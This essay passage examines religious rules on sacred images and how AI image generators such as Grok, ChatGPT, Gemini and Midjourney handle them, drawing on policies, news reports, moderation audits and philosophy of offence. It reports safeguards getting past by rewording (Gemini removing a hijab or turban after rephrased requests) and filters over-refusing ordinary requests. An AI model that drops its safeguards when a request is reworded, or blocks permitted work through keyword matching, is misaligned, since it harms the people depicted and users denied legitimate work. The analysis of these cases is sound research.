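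The Tibetan rite takes place largely in the imagination of the monks who perform it. Bell (2004), in *A Review of Yael Bentor's "Consecration of Images and Stūpas*, sets out its five main steps:

1. The monks visualise the object dissolving into emptiness.
2. They imagine a Buddha's form in its place.
3. They invite a power that pervades the whole universe to merge with that form.
4. They visualise the result turning back into an ordinary statue or painting.
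5. They ask the power to stay until the cycle of rebirth ends.

Bentor watched monks in Kathmandu spend three days in 1988 performing this rite for the Bodhanath Stupa, a huge domed monument. They could not bring the stupa into their assembly hall, so they captured its visualised form in a mirror and performed the rite on the mirror. Tibetan writers saw a paradox in inviting a power that is already everywhere. They answered that the invitation is real only in conventional terms, and that it helps people who have not yet understood that the power is everywhere.

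### Icons that need no rite

The bishops who condemned images at Hieria also complained that no prayer made an icon holy, so it remained "common and worthless, as the painter made it". *Does the Blessing of Icons Agree with or Contradict the Tradition* (Bigham, 2012) quotes the reply at the Second Council of Nicaea. The council did not claim to have such a prayer, but pointed out that Christians venerate the cross for its shape alone, and that giving an icon a person's name passes the honour on to that person.

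Nicephorus, a patriarch of Constantinople, later explained that things can become holy in two ways. Water needs a prayer of blessing, but a martyr becomes holy by imitating Christ. An icon, like a martyr, needs no blessing because its likeness to the person and the name written on it make it holy.

Many Orthodox priests now bless icons, and bishops often anoint them with holy oil. Bigham, an Orthodox priest, finds no Orthodox prayer for blessing icons before the 1640s, when Metropolitan Peter Moghila of Kiev published five short services. In a Greek version that followed in 1730, the bishop anoints the icon's four sides and asks God to send the Holy Spirit and an angel, so that God may accept every prayer offered through the icon. The publisher added a note comparing the prayer with Roman Catholic ones and blaming past "negligence" for its absence from Orthodox books.

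Nicodemus the Hagiorite, a monk on Mount Athos, rejected the newer practice of blessing icons. In *Is it Necessary to Bless Icons?*, an extract from his commentary on church law, he gives three reasons. Believers venerate an icon as soon as they see it, without asking whether anyone has blessed it. The old prayer books contain no such blessing, which he considers a Catholic import. Nobody anoints the pictures on church walls or street doors, though people venerate those too. Sanidopoulos (2016), in *Should Icons Be Blessed or Anointed?*, calls for the practice to end, and Ancient Faith's *Should Orthodox Christians Get Their Icons Blessed?* (2013) agrees that icons "are blessed already".

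Those who favour blessing icons have a practical argument. St. Elisabeth Convent's *what is blessable as icon in orthodox* (2017) describes a batch of icons by a promising painter, some of which did not receive a blessing because they had faulty compositions, misspelled or incorrect inscriptions, or saints whom the Orthodox Church does not recognise. The painter received a note explaining each refusal. Blessing served here as an inspection, though the writer complains that the final say usually belongs to parish priests, few of whom have studied icons. A leaflet from Orthodox in Cornwall says that a blessing is not strictly necessary, "but it is not so simple as that", because people want to know that their icon is valid.

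Bigham and Nicodemus have the better historical case that an icon doesn't need a blessing. The bishops at Nicaea could have answered their opponents by producing a prayer of blessing, but they defended its absence. Still, a prayer that adds no holiness can give a priest a reason to look at the icon.

### From unconsecrated to permitted

An image company could find it convenient to argue from the Hindu and Buddhist rites that if the rules for makers exist to make a statue fit to receive a god, they don't apply to a picture that will never receive one. On this view, a picture of Vishnu on a phone would be religiously inert, and a company could generate it without breaking the rules for temple sculptors. The encyclopedia article *Images* supports part of this argument, stating that an image used only as a visual marker usually needs no consecration.

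Some religious critics of AI images make a similar distinction, objecting far more strongly to their use in worship than to other uses. Dharma Renaissance's *Essential Guide*, a Hindu blog post, rejects AI images for worship except in rare cases, such as a little-known deity whose traditional pictures are hard to find, but generally accepts them as decorative phone wallpaper. A Catholic essay in Crisis Magazine argues that using AI art in prayer or worship is sacrilege, but answers "Perhaps" to whether a more private or non-sacred use could be justified. Neither writer has the authority to settle the question for a whole tradition.

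Priests and lamas can also refuse to consecrate a generated design, so the company doesn't have to guard the temple door.

But a picture can be used in worship without being permanently consecrated. Before a new Hindu community has consecrated its statues, a priest may invite the god to be present during worship and then let the god leave. eSamskriti's *What is PRANA PRATISHTA* describes a similar practice at festivals, where the priest invokes the deity into a *supari*, or areca nut, and asks it to leave afterwards. At home, devotees pray before printed pictures and phone screens without a temple rite. The Bangladeshi man who welcomed AI pictures as an aid to meditation also wanted one for devotion.

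Some Buddhists never perform the rite. According to Japanese Wiki Corpus' *Kaigen-hoyo (開眼法要)*, the Jodo Shinshu school has no concept of putting a soul into its main image of the Buddha, and holds a celebratory service instead. The image is still central to the school's worship, so a company would be wrong to treat every unconsecrated image as if it had no religious significance.

Orthodox theology raises a different problem for the argument. If an image generator produced a picture of Saint Nicholas with his traditional face and the correct inscription, then by Nicodemus's reasoning a believer could venerate it on sight, before any priest could reject it. The same reasoning makes it harder to object to a machine making the image, because if the shape of a cross is holy whichever carpenter made it, a true likeness might be holy whether or not anyone painted it. An Orthodox critic would have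 to object on other grounds, such as the Stoglav's demands on painters or doubts that the generated face is a true likeness.

The argument fails completely when the wrong is making an unauthorised likeness at all. The women who objected to the Wandjina stencils in Perth did not base their objection on the stencils being consecrated. A Muslim who holds that nobody may depict the Prophet has no reason to excuse a picture just because nobody will pray to it.

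The argument from consecration applies mainly to Hindu and Buddhist temple images, and only to the rule about who may make them. The rules about form may still apply to unconsecrated pictures. Dharma Renaissance asks for accuracy even in phone wallpaper, because a wrong colour or posture can spread as easily from a phone as from a shrine.

### Printed gods and printed icons

For more than a century, Hindus have had cheap sacred pictures that no temple sculptor measured. In 1894 the painter Raja Ravi Varma opened a press in Bombay that sold colour prints of the gods. Kajri Jain's *Gods in the Bazaar* (2007), a study of Indian calendar art, traces the business that grew up around such prints and their place in homes, shops and workplaces. People hang garlands on the prints and pray before them. The prints also gave a picture of a god to people whom many temples excluded because of their caste.

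The best-known early objections came from art critics. Ananda Coomaraswamy, a historian of Indian art, found Ravi Varma's treatment of sacred subjects theatrical and lacking in Indian feeling. Dharma Renaissance objects more specifically that posters and calendars in Ravi Varma's style spread a bias toward lighter skin tones for the gods, which Hindus still contend with. So the AI picture of a white-skinned Rama that disturbed another Bangladeshi devotee had precedents in print.

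The prints became accepted mainly because people used them. Temples continued to use and consecrate stone and bronze images, while households worshipped with paper prints. This supports the view that the rules for temple sculptors need not govern every picture of a god. The example also goes further than the wallpaper exception, because people worshipped the prints.

In about 1674, Patriarch Joachim of Moscow banned printing icons on paper or trading in them. He complained that untrained carvers distorted the holy faces, and that foreign Protestant prints gave the saints German features and clothes. Critics of image generators make much the same complaints about incompetent makers and foreign-looking saints.

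The ban did not last. By about 1900 icons were being made in "the factories of foreign industrialists", as the publisher's description of Gatrall and Greenfield's *Alter Icons* puts it, including Moscow works that printed them on tin. In 1901 Tsar Nicholas II founded a committee to protect traditional icon painting. It wanted machine-made icons banned, partly to save the painters' livelihoods, but failed to stop them. Many Orthodox homes and churches now have paper icons mounted on wood. Nicaea's definition allows icons in any fit material, which can include paper.

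Some Christians still rank printed icons below painted ones. The Catholic Monastery of the Holy Cross counts an icon as part of the liturgy because its painter fasts, it traditionally rests on an altar for forty days, and a priest blesses it. The monastery considers reproductions, including those on its website, to be devotional pictures, and holds that prayer before them is good but not a liturgical act. An AI-generated picture could have a similar lower status without anyone having to decide whether an AI is qualified to paint icons.

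The comparison between AI-generated images and printed icons is weaker when it comes to accuracy. A press copies an existing picture, so it can meet the Stoglav's requirement of faithful copying better than a painter can, and a bishop who approves one copy has in effect approved the whole print run. An image generator composes a new picture for each request, so one accurate picture of Saint Nicholas doesn't guarantee that the next will be accurate.

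Ravi Varma's prints are a closer match, since he too invented new compositions, but each print had a fixed design that buyers and critics could judge. Dharma Renaissance also warns that later AI models will learn the errors of earlier ones as if they were correct. The post gives no measurements, but the history of skin colour in Indian posters makes the worry plausible. A company could avoid much of this difficulty by having its system reproduce an icon that the church has already approved, as a printer would.

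## What image generators do now

The public usage policies of OpenAI, Google, xAI and Midjourney don't mention religious rules about images, such as requirements for approved icons or qualified makers. They cover harmful, hateful and offensive content, so they restrict a picture of a prophet or a god only if it falls into one of those categories. In practice, some systems have refused to depict sacred subjects that no published rule forbids.

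### OpenAI's change of March 2025

In March 2025 OpenAI gave ChatGPT a new image generator, based on its GPT-4o model, and relaxed its rules at the same time. Joanne Jang, who led the company's work on model behaviour, explained the decision in *Thoughts on setting policy for new AI capabilities* (2025). Jang wrote that OpenAI was moving away from blanket refusals in sensitive areas and towards preventing "real-world harm". Jang argued that employees of AI labs should not be the arbiters of what people may create. Broad restrictions always feel safest, in Jang's view, but they mean that small everyday benefits have to be justified against hypothetical disasters.

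When a request seemed offensive, OpenAI's staff asked themselves whether their discomfort came from personal opinion or from a potential for harm. The previous model had refused to make a person in a picture heavier or to make someone's eyes look more Asian. Jang thought these refusals implied that such features were offensive in themselves. The post covers only the staff's own discomfort and leaves open whether a believer's distress at a picture of the Prophet counts as harm.

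Jang named no religious subject, but two of the examples come close. OpenAI decided not to ban swastikas completely because they also appear in educational and cultural contexts. The swastika is sacred to Hindus, Buddhists and Jains, and a complete ban would have stopped a Hindu family from generating one for a wedding invitation. OpenAI also set up an opt-out list for public figures who don't want its models to depict them. Jang did not describe any way for a community to opt out on behalf of someone it reveres, such as Muhammad, who cannot do so himself.

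The Decoder's *OpenAI outlines new image generation rules for ChatGPT* suggests that competition and politics also played a part. xAI's Grok 3 placed almost no restrictions on images, and American AI companies were under pressure to be "less woke". Jang's post does not confirm either motive. The Decoder also reported that ChatGPT sometimes blocked requests for Studio Ghibli's style, although OpenAI's rules allowed studio styles, so a refusal did not reliably show what the company intended.

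### The written policies

OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the Model Spec, a long public document, as the company's "formal framework for model behavior". When OpenAI announced an earlier version, it said that no idea is inherently off limits for discussion as long as the model does no significant harm, and it encouraged thoughtful answers to culturally sensitive questions. That principle concerns discussion, and a model can explain the history of Muslim paintings of Muhammad without producing a new image of him.

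OpenAI's separate rules for users, the *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November 2026, don't mention religion or sacred depiction. They forbid harassment, threats, hate-based violence and the use of a person's likeness without consent in ways that could confuse people about what is authentic. The latest revision dealt with other matters, such as teenagers, national security and the training of rival models, according to OpenAI's *November 2026 Usage Policies update* (2026). Yet OpenAI's safety tests for ChatGPT Images 2.5 include religious figures and religious satire.

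OpenAI already restricts some uses according to who is involved. Users may build a tool that gives tailored advice requiring a licence only if a licensed professional is suitably involved. The company can also exempt approved partners from certain restrictions after reviewing the partner and the proposed use. A similar arrangement could let the Mowanjum artists, but not other users, generate images of a Wandjina. OpenAI would first have to restrict sacred images, which its usage policies do not currently do.

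Grok's rules now appear under the name SpaceXSI. SpaceXSI's *Acceptable Use Policy* (2026), which took effect on 14 August 2026, does not mention religion, sacred depiction or hate speech. It forbids users to undress real people or portray a person in a false light, but it treats these as violations of privacy and publicity rights, which protect the person in the picture. It also forbids content that is illegal "in the relevant jurisdiction". Pakistan outlaws insulting the Prophet and the United States does not, so the same picture could break Grok's rules in one country but not the other.

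Google's *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy* (last modified 17 December 2024) doesn't mention religion either. It forbids hatred and insults, with possible exceptions for educational, documentary, scientific or artistic purposes. Google's *Policy guidelines for the Gemini app* go further, with a stated goal of avoiding outputs that could cause "real-world harm or offence". Offence alone can therefore be a reason to avoid an output, whereas Jang wanted staff to look past it. Elsewhere Google lists religious beliefs among potentially divisive topics. These statements don't settle whether Gemini should draw a prophet.

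Midjourney's *Community Guidelines* have the broadest wording. They forbid "inherently disrespectful" images and warn that content may be offensive if people can view it as "in some way derogatory to a community". The guidelines don't mention sacred depiction, but a moderator could apply the second phrase to almost any picture of Muhammad. Midjourney also tells users that it takes their feedback seriously but that its decision making is not a democracy, so a religious body could complain but would have no formal say.

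Most of this wording protects living people. Microsoft's online rules for Image Creator in April 2024, for example, forbade users to attack or degrade people because of their religious affiliation. A picture of Muhammad holding a bomb arguably breaks such a rule, since it presents Muslims as terrorists. Many Muslims also object to dignified portraits of him, which attack nobody. A system that refuses both kinds of picture is applying a rule about who may be depicted, and none of the four companies' usage policies contains such a rule.

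### Grok's answers about Muhammad and Jesus

The picture of Muhammad with a bomb dates from August 2024, when Grok's image tool was new. SiliconANGLE (2024) mentioned the picture on 14 August and reported that users sometimes received a message saying the tool couldn't generate the kind of image they requested. xAI therefore had some filters, but they did not catch this picture.

ChatGPT rejected prompts of this sort at the time, citing terms of service against real-world violence, explicit content and disrespect to religious figures, the Guardian reported. The bomb alone would have triggered the rule on violence, so the refusals don't show how ChatGPT would have treated a peaceful portrait.

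Al Bawaba reported on 16 February 2026 that Grok had refused to depict Muhammad at all when Laura Loomer asked. The report does not give the date of the exchange or the version of Grok. In the refusal, Grok followed the Prophet's name with "peace be upon him", as Muslims do, and put the number of Muslims worldwide at 1.9 to 2 billion. In another reply, it listed depictions of the Prophet among the offensive content it avoids. Loomer said she would ask every AI model for the same picture, and urged her followers to try Grok, Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini and post the results. Such posts would be a poor test because people word their requests differently and choose which answers to publish.

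xAI had been in serious trouble the month before. As SmarterArticles' *Unveiled by a Prompt* (2026) recounts, users of X found in early January that Grok would put women from other people's photographs into bikinis or underwear. Indonesia temporarily blocked Grok, Malaysia followed a day later, and the British regulator Ofcom opened an investigation into X on 12 January. Two days after that, X announced that it had stopped the Grok account from editing real people into revealing clothing.

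Indonesia and Malaysia have Muslim majorities, so xAI had a commercial reason to avoid offending them again. But those governments acted over sexual images, and Grok's refusal to depict Muhammad may have begun before that scandal. The 2024 and 2026 reports also concern different requests, one of them openly hostile. They show that Grok behaved differently on two occasions, but not when or why xAI changed its behaviour.

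In October 2026, a user asked Grok to remove the "fake gods" from an image, and it left Jesus in. IBTimes UK's *Grok AI Chatbot Stated Jesus Did Not Qualify as a Fake God* (2026) reports that Grok defended the choice with historical sources and Christian claims, while stating that it had no religious belief. Carrying out the request required deciding which gods are real, and Grok could have declined for that reason.

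The episode also complicates Grok's appeal to Islamic consensus. Islam counts Jesus as a prophet, and many Muslims object to pictures of any prophet. If Grok applied that view to every prophet, it would have declined to produce the edited picture. But most Christians welcome images of Jesus, so Grok may apply their view to him instead. A company that defers to religious communities needs a way to decide whose rule applies when two of them revere the same figure.

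### Tests with religious dress

On 1 October 2026 the Guardian published a test of how several AI systems handled similar requests involving more than one religion, though the requests concerned clothing rather than sacred figures. According to SmarterArticles, the reporter Johana Bhuiyan gave four AI assistants a picture of a woman in a hijab and asked them to remove the hijab. ChatGPT and Grok did so. Google's Gemini at first refused to remove clothing or head coverings without the person's consent, but uncovered the woman's hair when Bhuiyan asked it to make her look more "western". Anthropic's Claude doesn't generate or edit images, and said it would not make the edit anyway.

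The newspaper then asked for the removal of a Sikh man's turban and a Catholic nun's habit. ChatGPT removed both. Gemini removed the habit, and removed the turban after the request was reworded. For comparison, the reporter asked ChatGPT and Grok to remove a woman's dress, and both declined. ChatGPT replied that taking off a hijab changes a head covering, while taking off a dress would expose the body. Grok called the hijab edit "a relatively straightforward clothing/hair change".

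These systems followed a secular idea of nudity. ChatGPT later acknowledged that exposing a woman's hair could seriously violate her privacy or religious practice, so it had made the edit despite having the relevant information. It treated the three religions equally, protecting none of them. Gemini at first resisted removing the hijab and apparently the turban, but not the habit. With so few requests, that difference could be chance. The woman in the picture was also AI-generated, so the systems may have had less reason for caution than with a real person.

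Grok's removal of the hijab, which many Muslims regard as a religious duty, is hard to reconcile with a general policy of following Islamic norms. Eight months earlier, Grok had cited the feelings of nearly two billion Muslims as a reason not to depict the Prophet. Grok may have been updated in between, but a specific instruction about Muhammad would explain both results more simply.

Users had been making edits like this for months. Between 6 and 9 January, the magazine WIRED reviewed 500 images that Grok had generated. In about 5% of them, Grok had removed or added a woman's religious or cultural clothing at a user's request. In one case, a user with more than 180,000 followers asked Grok to take the hijabs off three Muslim women and dress them in revealing outfits for a party. The result received more than 700,000 views.

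Some image tools remove hijabs even when the user has no hostile intent. In Dawn's *AI algorithms have anti-Muslim biases* (2026), a researcher at the University of California, Berkeley describes uploading photographs of women in hijabs to 25 paid image and headshot services. Of these, 22 replaced the hijab with generated hair, and the other three gave inconsistent results. If nobody asked for the change, the most likely cause is a lack of suitable training pictures rather than a decision about religion. A guardrail that only blocked offensive requests would not have prevented it.

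### Audits of what systems block

Researchers have studied refusals more systematically, though mostly with older systems and other subjects. *Exploring the Boundaries of Content Moderation in Text-to-Image Generation* (Riccio, Curto and Oliver, 2024) audited three Stability AI models, Midjourney, and OpenAI's DALL-E 3, which was accessed through Microsoft's Image Creator. The researchers gave each model the same 161 prompts about people who might face social stigma, most of which asked for a hyperrealistic portrait. The systems censored 24.17% of the 805 attempts.

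The researchers counted six kinds of censorship. A system could reject the prompt, ask for a more specific one, withhold the finished picture, blur it, show a black screen, or return fewer than four pictures. Rejecting the prompt was the most common. DALL-E 3 was the strictest system and Midjourney the most permissive.

Twenty of the prompts dealt with ethnicity and religion. The researchers found little or no moderation in the groups they didn't list as heavily moderated, including this one. This suggests that in 2024 a request for a portrait of an ordinary believer was fairly unlikely to be blocked. The audit did not test gods or prophets. The researchers' summary of the content forbidden by five providers' guidelines had no category for religion, although ChatGPT's refusals by then cited disrespect to religious figures. Either OpenAI treated such disrespect as hate or shocking content,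 or ChatGPT was following instructions that the public guidelines didn't spell out.

Much of the blocking looked accidental. Four of the five systems rejected a prompt for a breastfeeding baby, while all five accepted one for a mafia boss. Every system rejected any prompt containing the word "nude", even one for museum visitors looking at a nude sculpture. Some prompts without the word produced pictures of nudity, which the systems allowed. Riccio and colleagues concluded that the filters were probably matching keywords regardless of context.

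Filters of that kind could also block sacred art. DALL-E 3 moderated 83% of the prompts on artistic nudity, some of which referred to Indian sculpture and Australian rock art. Digambara Jains depict their great teachers naked to show that the teachers have given up all possessions. A nudity filter might block a Jain's request for a correct image but allow a clothed version that breaks the tradition's rule on form.

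The systems in the audit are now obsolete, and the researchers did not repeat their prompts to measure random variation. A University of Chicago study led by Lan Gao and presented in 2025 suggests that such variation matters. Gao's team analysed the policies of 14 generative AI tools and more than a thousand public Reddit posts about moderation. Most companies state what they prohibit, but they often scatter the guidance across terms, help pages and FAQs, and few explain how to appeal.

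Reddit users reported that identical requests sometimes succeeded and sometimes failed, seemingly depending on luck or the account. The explanations they received were often generic. People who post about a filter are more likely than other users to have a complaint, so the posts can't show how often this happens. But they are a reason not to infer a policy from a single refusal, including the one Loomer received.

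### Advice about changing religion

Sending AI systems many identical requests makes it easier to compare how they treat different religions. Israelsen, Carty and colleagues (2026) did this with text in *When AI Takes Sides on Questions of Faith*. They told 20 language models that the user had belonged to one religion for life and now felt drawn to another, and asked for the models' thoughts. The 14 categories, which included atheists and agnostics, made 182 ordered pairs, with "Hindu to Sikh" and "Sikh to Hindu" counted separately. The 20 models gave 3,640 responses in all.

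GPT 5.4 scored each response from 1, for strong discouragement, to 7, for strong encouragement. In a sample of 28 responses that six people also rated, its score was within a point of the human consensus 88% of the time. The researchers then compared two averages for each religion *r*: the score when the user wanted to join it, J, and the score when the user wanted to leave it, L. With R religions, a model's overall asymmetry is

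Asymmetry = (1/R) Σ |Jᵣ − Lᵣ|

If a model averages 5 for joining a religion and 3 for leaving it, that religion adds 2 to the sum. A model that treats joining and leaving alike for every religion scores zero, even if it encourages every conversion.

None of the models treated joining and leaving alike. On average they favoured Catholics, Bahá'ís and Sikhs, and disfavoured Jehovah's Witnesses, atheists and agnostics. The averages for Sunni and Shiite Muslims were close to even. But the models disagreed about Buddhism, which Grok 4.20 and GPT 5.4 disfavoured and Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6 favoured.

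Grok 4.20 had the strongest asymmetry. It favoured atheism and agnosticism, which several other models disfavoured, so its defence of Jesus in October is poor evidence of a general Christian bias. The researchers suspect that much of the difference between models comes from the companies' later training, not just the original training text.

Israelsen and colleagues do not call these results bias. Some religions accept converts more readily than others, and some require converts to give up more, so a careful adviser might also give uneven answers. The study did not include indigenous traditions such as the Wandjina tradition.

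The study is indirect evidence about pictures. When a language model rewrites image requests, its attitude to a religion could affect the picture, but the filters around it may block the request regardless. The researchers also measured encouragement, not refusal. A model could be neutral about converting to Islam and still refuse every picture of Muhammad, or favour Sikhism and freely generate pictures of the Gurus that Sikh authorities have asked companies to stop producing.

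### Possible reasons for the refusals

Grok's refusal could reflect deference, fear of violence, the law or an overcautious filter. The removal of the hijab is evidence against a general policy of deferring to Islam, but xAI could still be deferring on images of the Prophet.

Fear of violence could explain all three of Grok's reported responses, since editing a picture of Jesus or removing a hijab is less likely to provoke an armed attack than depicting the Prophet. None of the four companies' policies lists this risk as a reason to refuse a picture, though a company that feared violence might not say so publicly.

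The law is a weak explanation for a refusal in the United States, where the constitution protects even a hostile picture of Muhammad, though a company might find it simpler to apply the strictest country's law everywhere. The events of January show that governments can change what Grok produces within days, but the change may cover only what they complained about. X restricted images of people in revealing clothing, but nine months later Grok still removed a headscarf on request.

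Accidental blocking is a serious possibility for any single refusal, given the complaints that Gao's team collected and the neutral prompts that Nano Banana 2 blocked in *IMPLICIT-Bench*. It is less likely in Grok's case, because a second reply also listed depictions of the Prophet as something Grok avoids.

A better test would repeat each request many times, from new accounts in several countries. The requests could include a respectful Muhammad, a hostile one, a Sikh Guru and a Wandjina. If refusals varied at random, the most likely cause would be the filter, whereas variation by country would more likely come from the law. If a system refused to depict Muhammad everywhere but drew the Wandjina, that would suggest its developers wanted to avoid danger or had never heard of the elders' rule. Asking the system about the rule beforehand would help distinguish those two explanations.

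Even a refusal of all four could come from courtesy rather than deference, so outsiders would need to see the company's instructions to its model to tell which.

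## The case for generating freely

The objection that OpenAI's Joanne Jang raised in *Thoughts on setting policy for new AI capabilities* to lab employees deciding what people may create applies to every subject. A more specific argument for free generation starts from the fact that many users don't belong to the religion whose rule they would be breaking:

1. A religious rule binds the people who accept it, and nobody else.
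2. A user who doesn't accept a rule therefore does no wrong by breaking it.
3. A general-purpose tool should not enforce on every user a rule that binds only some of them.
4. An image generator should therefore not refuse a picture merely because a religious rule forbids it.

People already reason this way about food. Jews who keep kosher don't think a Christian sins by eating pork, and a supermarket wrongs nobody by selling it. Similarly, a word processor lets anyone type the name of God, even though Jewish scribes must follow rules when they write it.

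Some religious authorities have held that their rules also apply to people outside the community. March (2018), in *Can We All Treat Blasphemy as Taboo?*, describes how medieval Muslim jurists listed the acts by which a non-Muslim living under Muslim rule lost the state's protection. Two of the six acts al-Nawawi named were ways of speaking badly of the Qur'an or the Prophet. These jurists assumed a Muslim government. Ibn Taymiyyah, who wrote a long treatise on punishing such insults, told Muslims who were not in power to bear them patiently.

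The elders' rule about the Wandjina is harder to fit into the argument, because it is aimed largely at outsiders. Someone who takes my bicycle steals it even if they reject my claim to own it. If the three peoples hold the Wandjina in something like the way people own property, an outsider's disbelief doesn't excuse breaking the rule. The claim that religious rules bind only believers is plausible for rules that resemble a diet, but it is circular when applied to rules that resemble ownership.

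A user can also do wrong without breaking any religious rule. Someone who sends a Muslim colleague a picture of Muhammad holding a bomb has harassed that colleague, whatever either of them believes about images.

### Equal treatment

A company that enforced every tradition's rules would have to refuse many image requests. Some Muslim scholars forbid pictures of any person or animal, so an image generator that followed their rule would be limited to subjects such as landscapes and fruit. Some Protestants forbid pictures of Jesus, while the Second Council of Nicaea approved them, so no single policy can follow both.

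A company that enforces only some communities' rules has to choose which ones, and the history of blasphemy law suggests that such choices tend to favor the dominant religion. British film censors refused to certify a short film, *Visions of Ecstasy*, because they thought it could be successfully prosecuted for blasphemy. Bertram (2006) raised the case in *Cartoon unwisdom* after the Danish newspaper *Jyllands-Posten* published twelve cartoons of Muhammad. He defended the newspaper's right to print them, but thought free speech suffered if Muslims could truthfully say that the law protected only Christian feelings.

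The European Court of Human Rights upheld the British decision in 1996. Two years earlier it had upheld Austria's seizure of a film that mocked God, Jesus and Mary, after the government pointed out that 87% of people in the Tyrol, where a cinema planned to show it, were Catholic. In 2005 the court sided with Turkey over a book that offended the country's Muslim majority. The anthropologist Saba Mahmood concludes in *Religious Reason and Secular Affect* (2009) that a law concerned with public order will favour the majority religion. Private bodies can have the same bias. She cites a Guardian report that *Jyllands-Posten* had earlier turned down drawings of Jesus for fear of an outcry.

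An image company that sells in most countries has no single majority to please, so it is more likely to favour communities that can get its product blocked or that have an office that can write to it.

Unequal protection can be fixed by protecting everyone or no one. England chose to protect no one, abolishing its blasphemy offences in May 2008 after a failed attempt to use them against Salman Rushdie's novel *The Satanic Verses*, according to *English Blasphemy*. The drawback of protecting everyone, March observes, is that if people must respect whatever others call sacred, everyone has an incentive to call the things they value sacred.

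Simpson (2018), in *Regulating Offense, Nurturing Offense*, suggests that protecting people from offence could also make them feel more of it. He separates "raw" offence, an immediate aversion, from "processed" offence, which lasts because the person has judged the act intolerable. He argues that a law against offensive conduct encourages people to treat their raw feelings as deserving special concern, so more of those feelings become lasting grievances. His argument rests on plausibility rather than data, and he admits that evidence could prove him wrong. A chatbot's refusal carries less authority than a statute, so any such effect would probably be weaker.

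The demand for equal treatment rules out favouritism but not every refusal. A company could judge each picture by how many people it would hurt and how badly, and apply that test to all religions. It would then refuse to depict some traditions' subjects more often than others', for a reason unrelated to their power. To object to that policy, a defender of free generation has to argue that hurt feelings are not a good enough reason to refuse a picture.

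### Dworkin on ridicule

The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin argued against legal bans on ridicule in "The Right to Ridicule", which The New York Review of Books published in March 2006, after riots over the Danish cartoons. He argued that a law is legitimate only if everyone was free to speak for or against it. He counted ridicule as part of that freedom because a joke restated politely no longer expresses the same thing. He concluded that nobody in a democracy can have a right not to be insulted.

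Dworkin thought minorities had to accept this along with everyone else. If Muslims want a law to stop the police from singling out people who look Muslim for searches, he argued, the law's opponents must be free to claim, even in a cartoon, that Islam is committed to terrorism, though he thought the claim misguided. No religion, he wrote, may "legislate for everyone about what can or cannot be drawn", any more than about what people eat. When Muslims complained that several European countries punished Holocaust denial but not insults to the Prophet, he agreed that they had a point and proposed repealing the laws on Holocaust denial.

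This reasoning best protects the most offensive pictures, since political satire is most closely connected to lawmaking. A dignified portrait of Muhammad for a schoolbook contributes little to any debate about policing. Dworkin's rule against religious legislation would still stop the state from banning the portrait, but he was writing about what governments may forbid, and his argument doesn't oblige anyone to draw it.

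### Offence without a witness

Joel Feinberg, another liberal philosopher, believed that offence could sometimes justify a criminal law. In *Offense to Others* (1985) he asks readers to imagine a bus ride on which other passengers do 31 shocking or revolting things, such as eating vomit or smashing the face of a corpse. None of this injures the reader, yet most readers will want the law to stop some of it. Feinberg compares such conduct to a piercing noise, which restricts people's freedom by taking over their attention.

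Stanley Brubaker, a political scientist who reviewed the book in 1986, sets out the balancing test that follows. It weighs the seriousness of the offence against the reasonableness of the conduct. Seriousness depends on the offence's magnitude, how easily people can avoid it, and whether they chose to expose themselves to it. Reasonableness depends on the conduct's importance to the person doing it, its social value, where it takes place, whether a less offensive way exists, and whether the motive is spite.

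If a teacher generates a respectful picture of Muhammad for a lesson on Persian painting, Muslims outside the classroom can avoid it without effort. The balance favours the teacher, at least if no Muslim pupil has to look. If someone posts the picture with the bomb on a mosque's web page, the worshippers haven't chosen to see it and the motive is plainly spite. Feinberg's test depends mostly on what people do with a picture once they have it, which an image generator usually has no information about.

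Being able to avoid an offensive image seems not to prevent what Feinberg calls profound offence. Some acts, such as desecrating an icon, upset people who merely know about them. Cohen-Almagor (2020), in *Taking Profound Offence Seriously*, notes that the Danish cartoons deeply offended many Muslims who had not read the newspaper. Such a believer could be just as upset to learn that a popular app will draw the Prophet for anyone.

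Feinberg replied that people in this state are complaining about the act's wrongness rather than their own discomfort, since they would think it wrong even if it had not upset them. They are therefore asking the law to punish immorality as such, which he thought a liberal state must refuse to do when the act violates nobody's rights. He made exceptions where the offence is also personal, as when a widow learns that researchers have smashed her dead husband's face in an experiment, or where somebody advertises the conduct on a neon sign. By that reasoning, a company that ran advertisements for pictures of Muhammad would be easier to criticise than one that quietly answered private requests.

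Brubaker found this reply persuasive only for readers who were already liberals. He thought anyone truly shaken by the desecration of an icon would give up liberalism before the objection. Cohen-Almagor stays within liberalism but gives more weight to offence that people can't avoid knowing about. In 1977 a Nazi party planned a rally in Skokie, a Chicago suburb that was home to hundreds of Holocaust survivors. Even indoors with the curtains drawn, the survivors would have known who was outside. Cohen-Almagor would restrict speech only when the offence is comparable to physical harm, and the case for restriction is stronger when the speaker intends the offence and the victims can't escape it. A respectful portrait would rarely meet that standard, though a campaign of hostile pictures aimed at particular believers might.

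### Mahmood on injury, and March's reply

Mahmood thought both sides of the cartoon dispute had misunderstood why the cartoons hurt Muslims. Both assumed that a religion is a set of beliefs, and that the cartoonists had broken a ban on pictures that Muslims believe in. She had interviewed devout Muslims who condemned the riots but spoke of grief. A man in his sixties in Cairo told her he would have felt less wounded if the cartoons had mocked his own dead parents.

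She explains this by the way many Muslims relate to the Prophet. They try to dress, eat, sleep and speak to others as he did, until his example becomes part of their character. She calls this bond *schesis*, a word from Aristotle that defenders of icons also used for the living relation between an image and the person it shows. She argues that the cartoons wounded Muslims through this bond, and that many of them were not objecting mainly to a broken prohibition.

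If she is right, the argument from non-membership does not address the actual complaint. An insult to a man's mother can hurt him even though the speaker never promised to honour her. The speaker's reply that only her children have a duty to honour her would be beside the point.

But Mahmood's account supports a blanket refusal less than it may appear to. Her interviews concern ridicule, and she says that the offence did not lie in breaking a rule against images, so it is unclear whether a respectful portrait would offend. The British sociologist Modood (2006) makes a similar distinction in *The Liberal Dilemma*. The cartoons grew out of a search for someone to illustrate a children's book about Muhammad. Modood thought many Muslims would have found such illustrations distasteful, but he put the cartoons "in an entirely different league of offence" because they attacked Muslims, most notoriously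 by linking the Prophet with terrorism.

Mahmood also doubted that law could repair the injury, because courts would have to translate it into their own terms and would change it in doing so. She hoped instead that the majority's ethical sensibilities would slowly change. A filter that blocks the word "Muhammad" has the same defect as a statute, because it replaces a relationship with a rule about subject matter.

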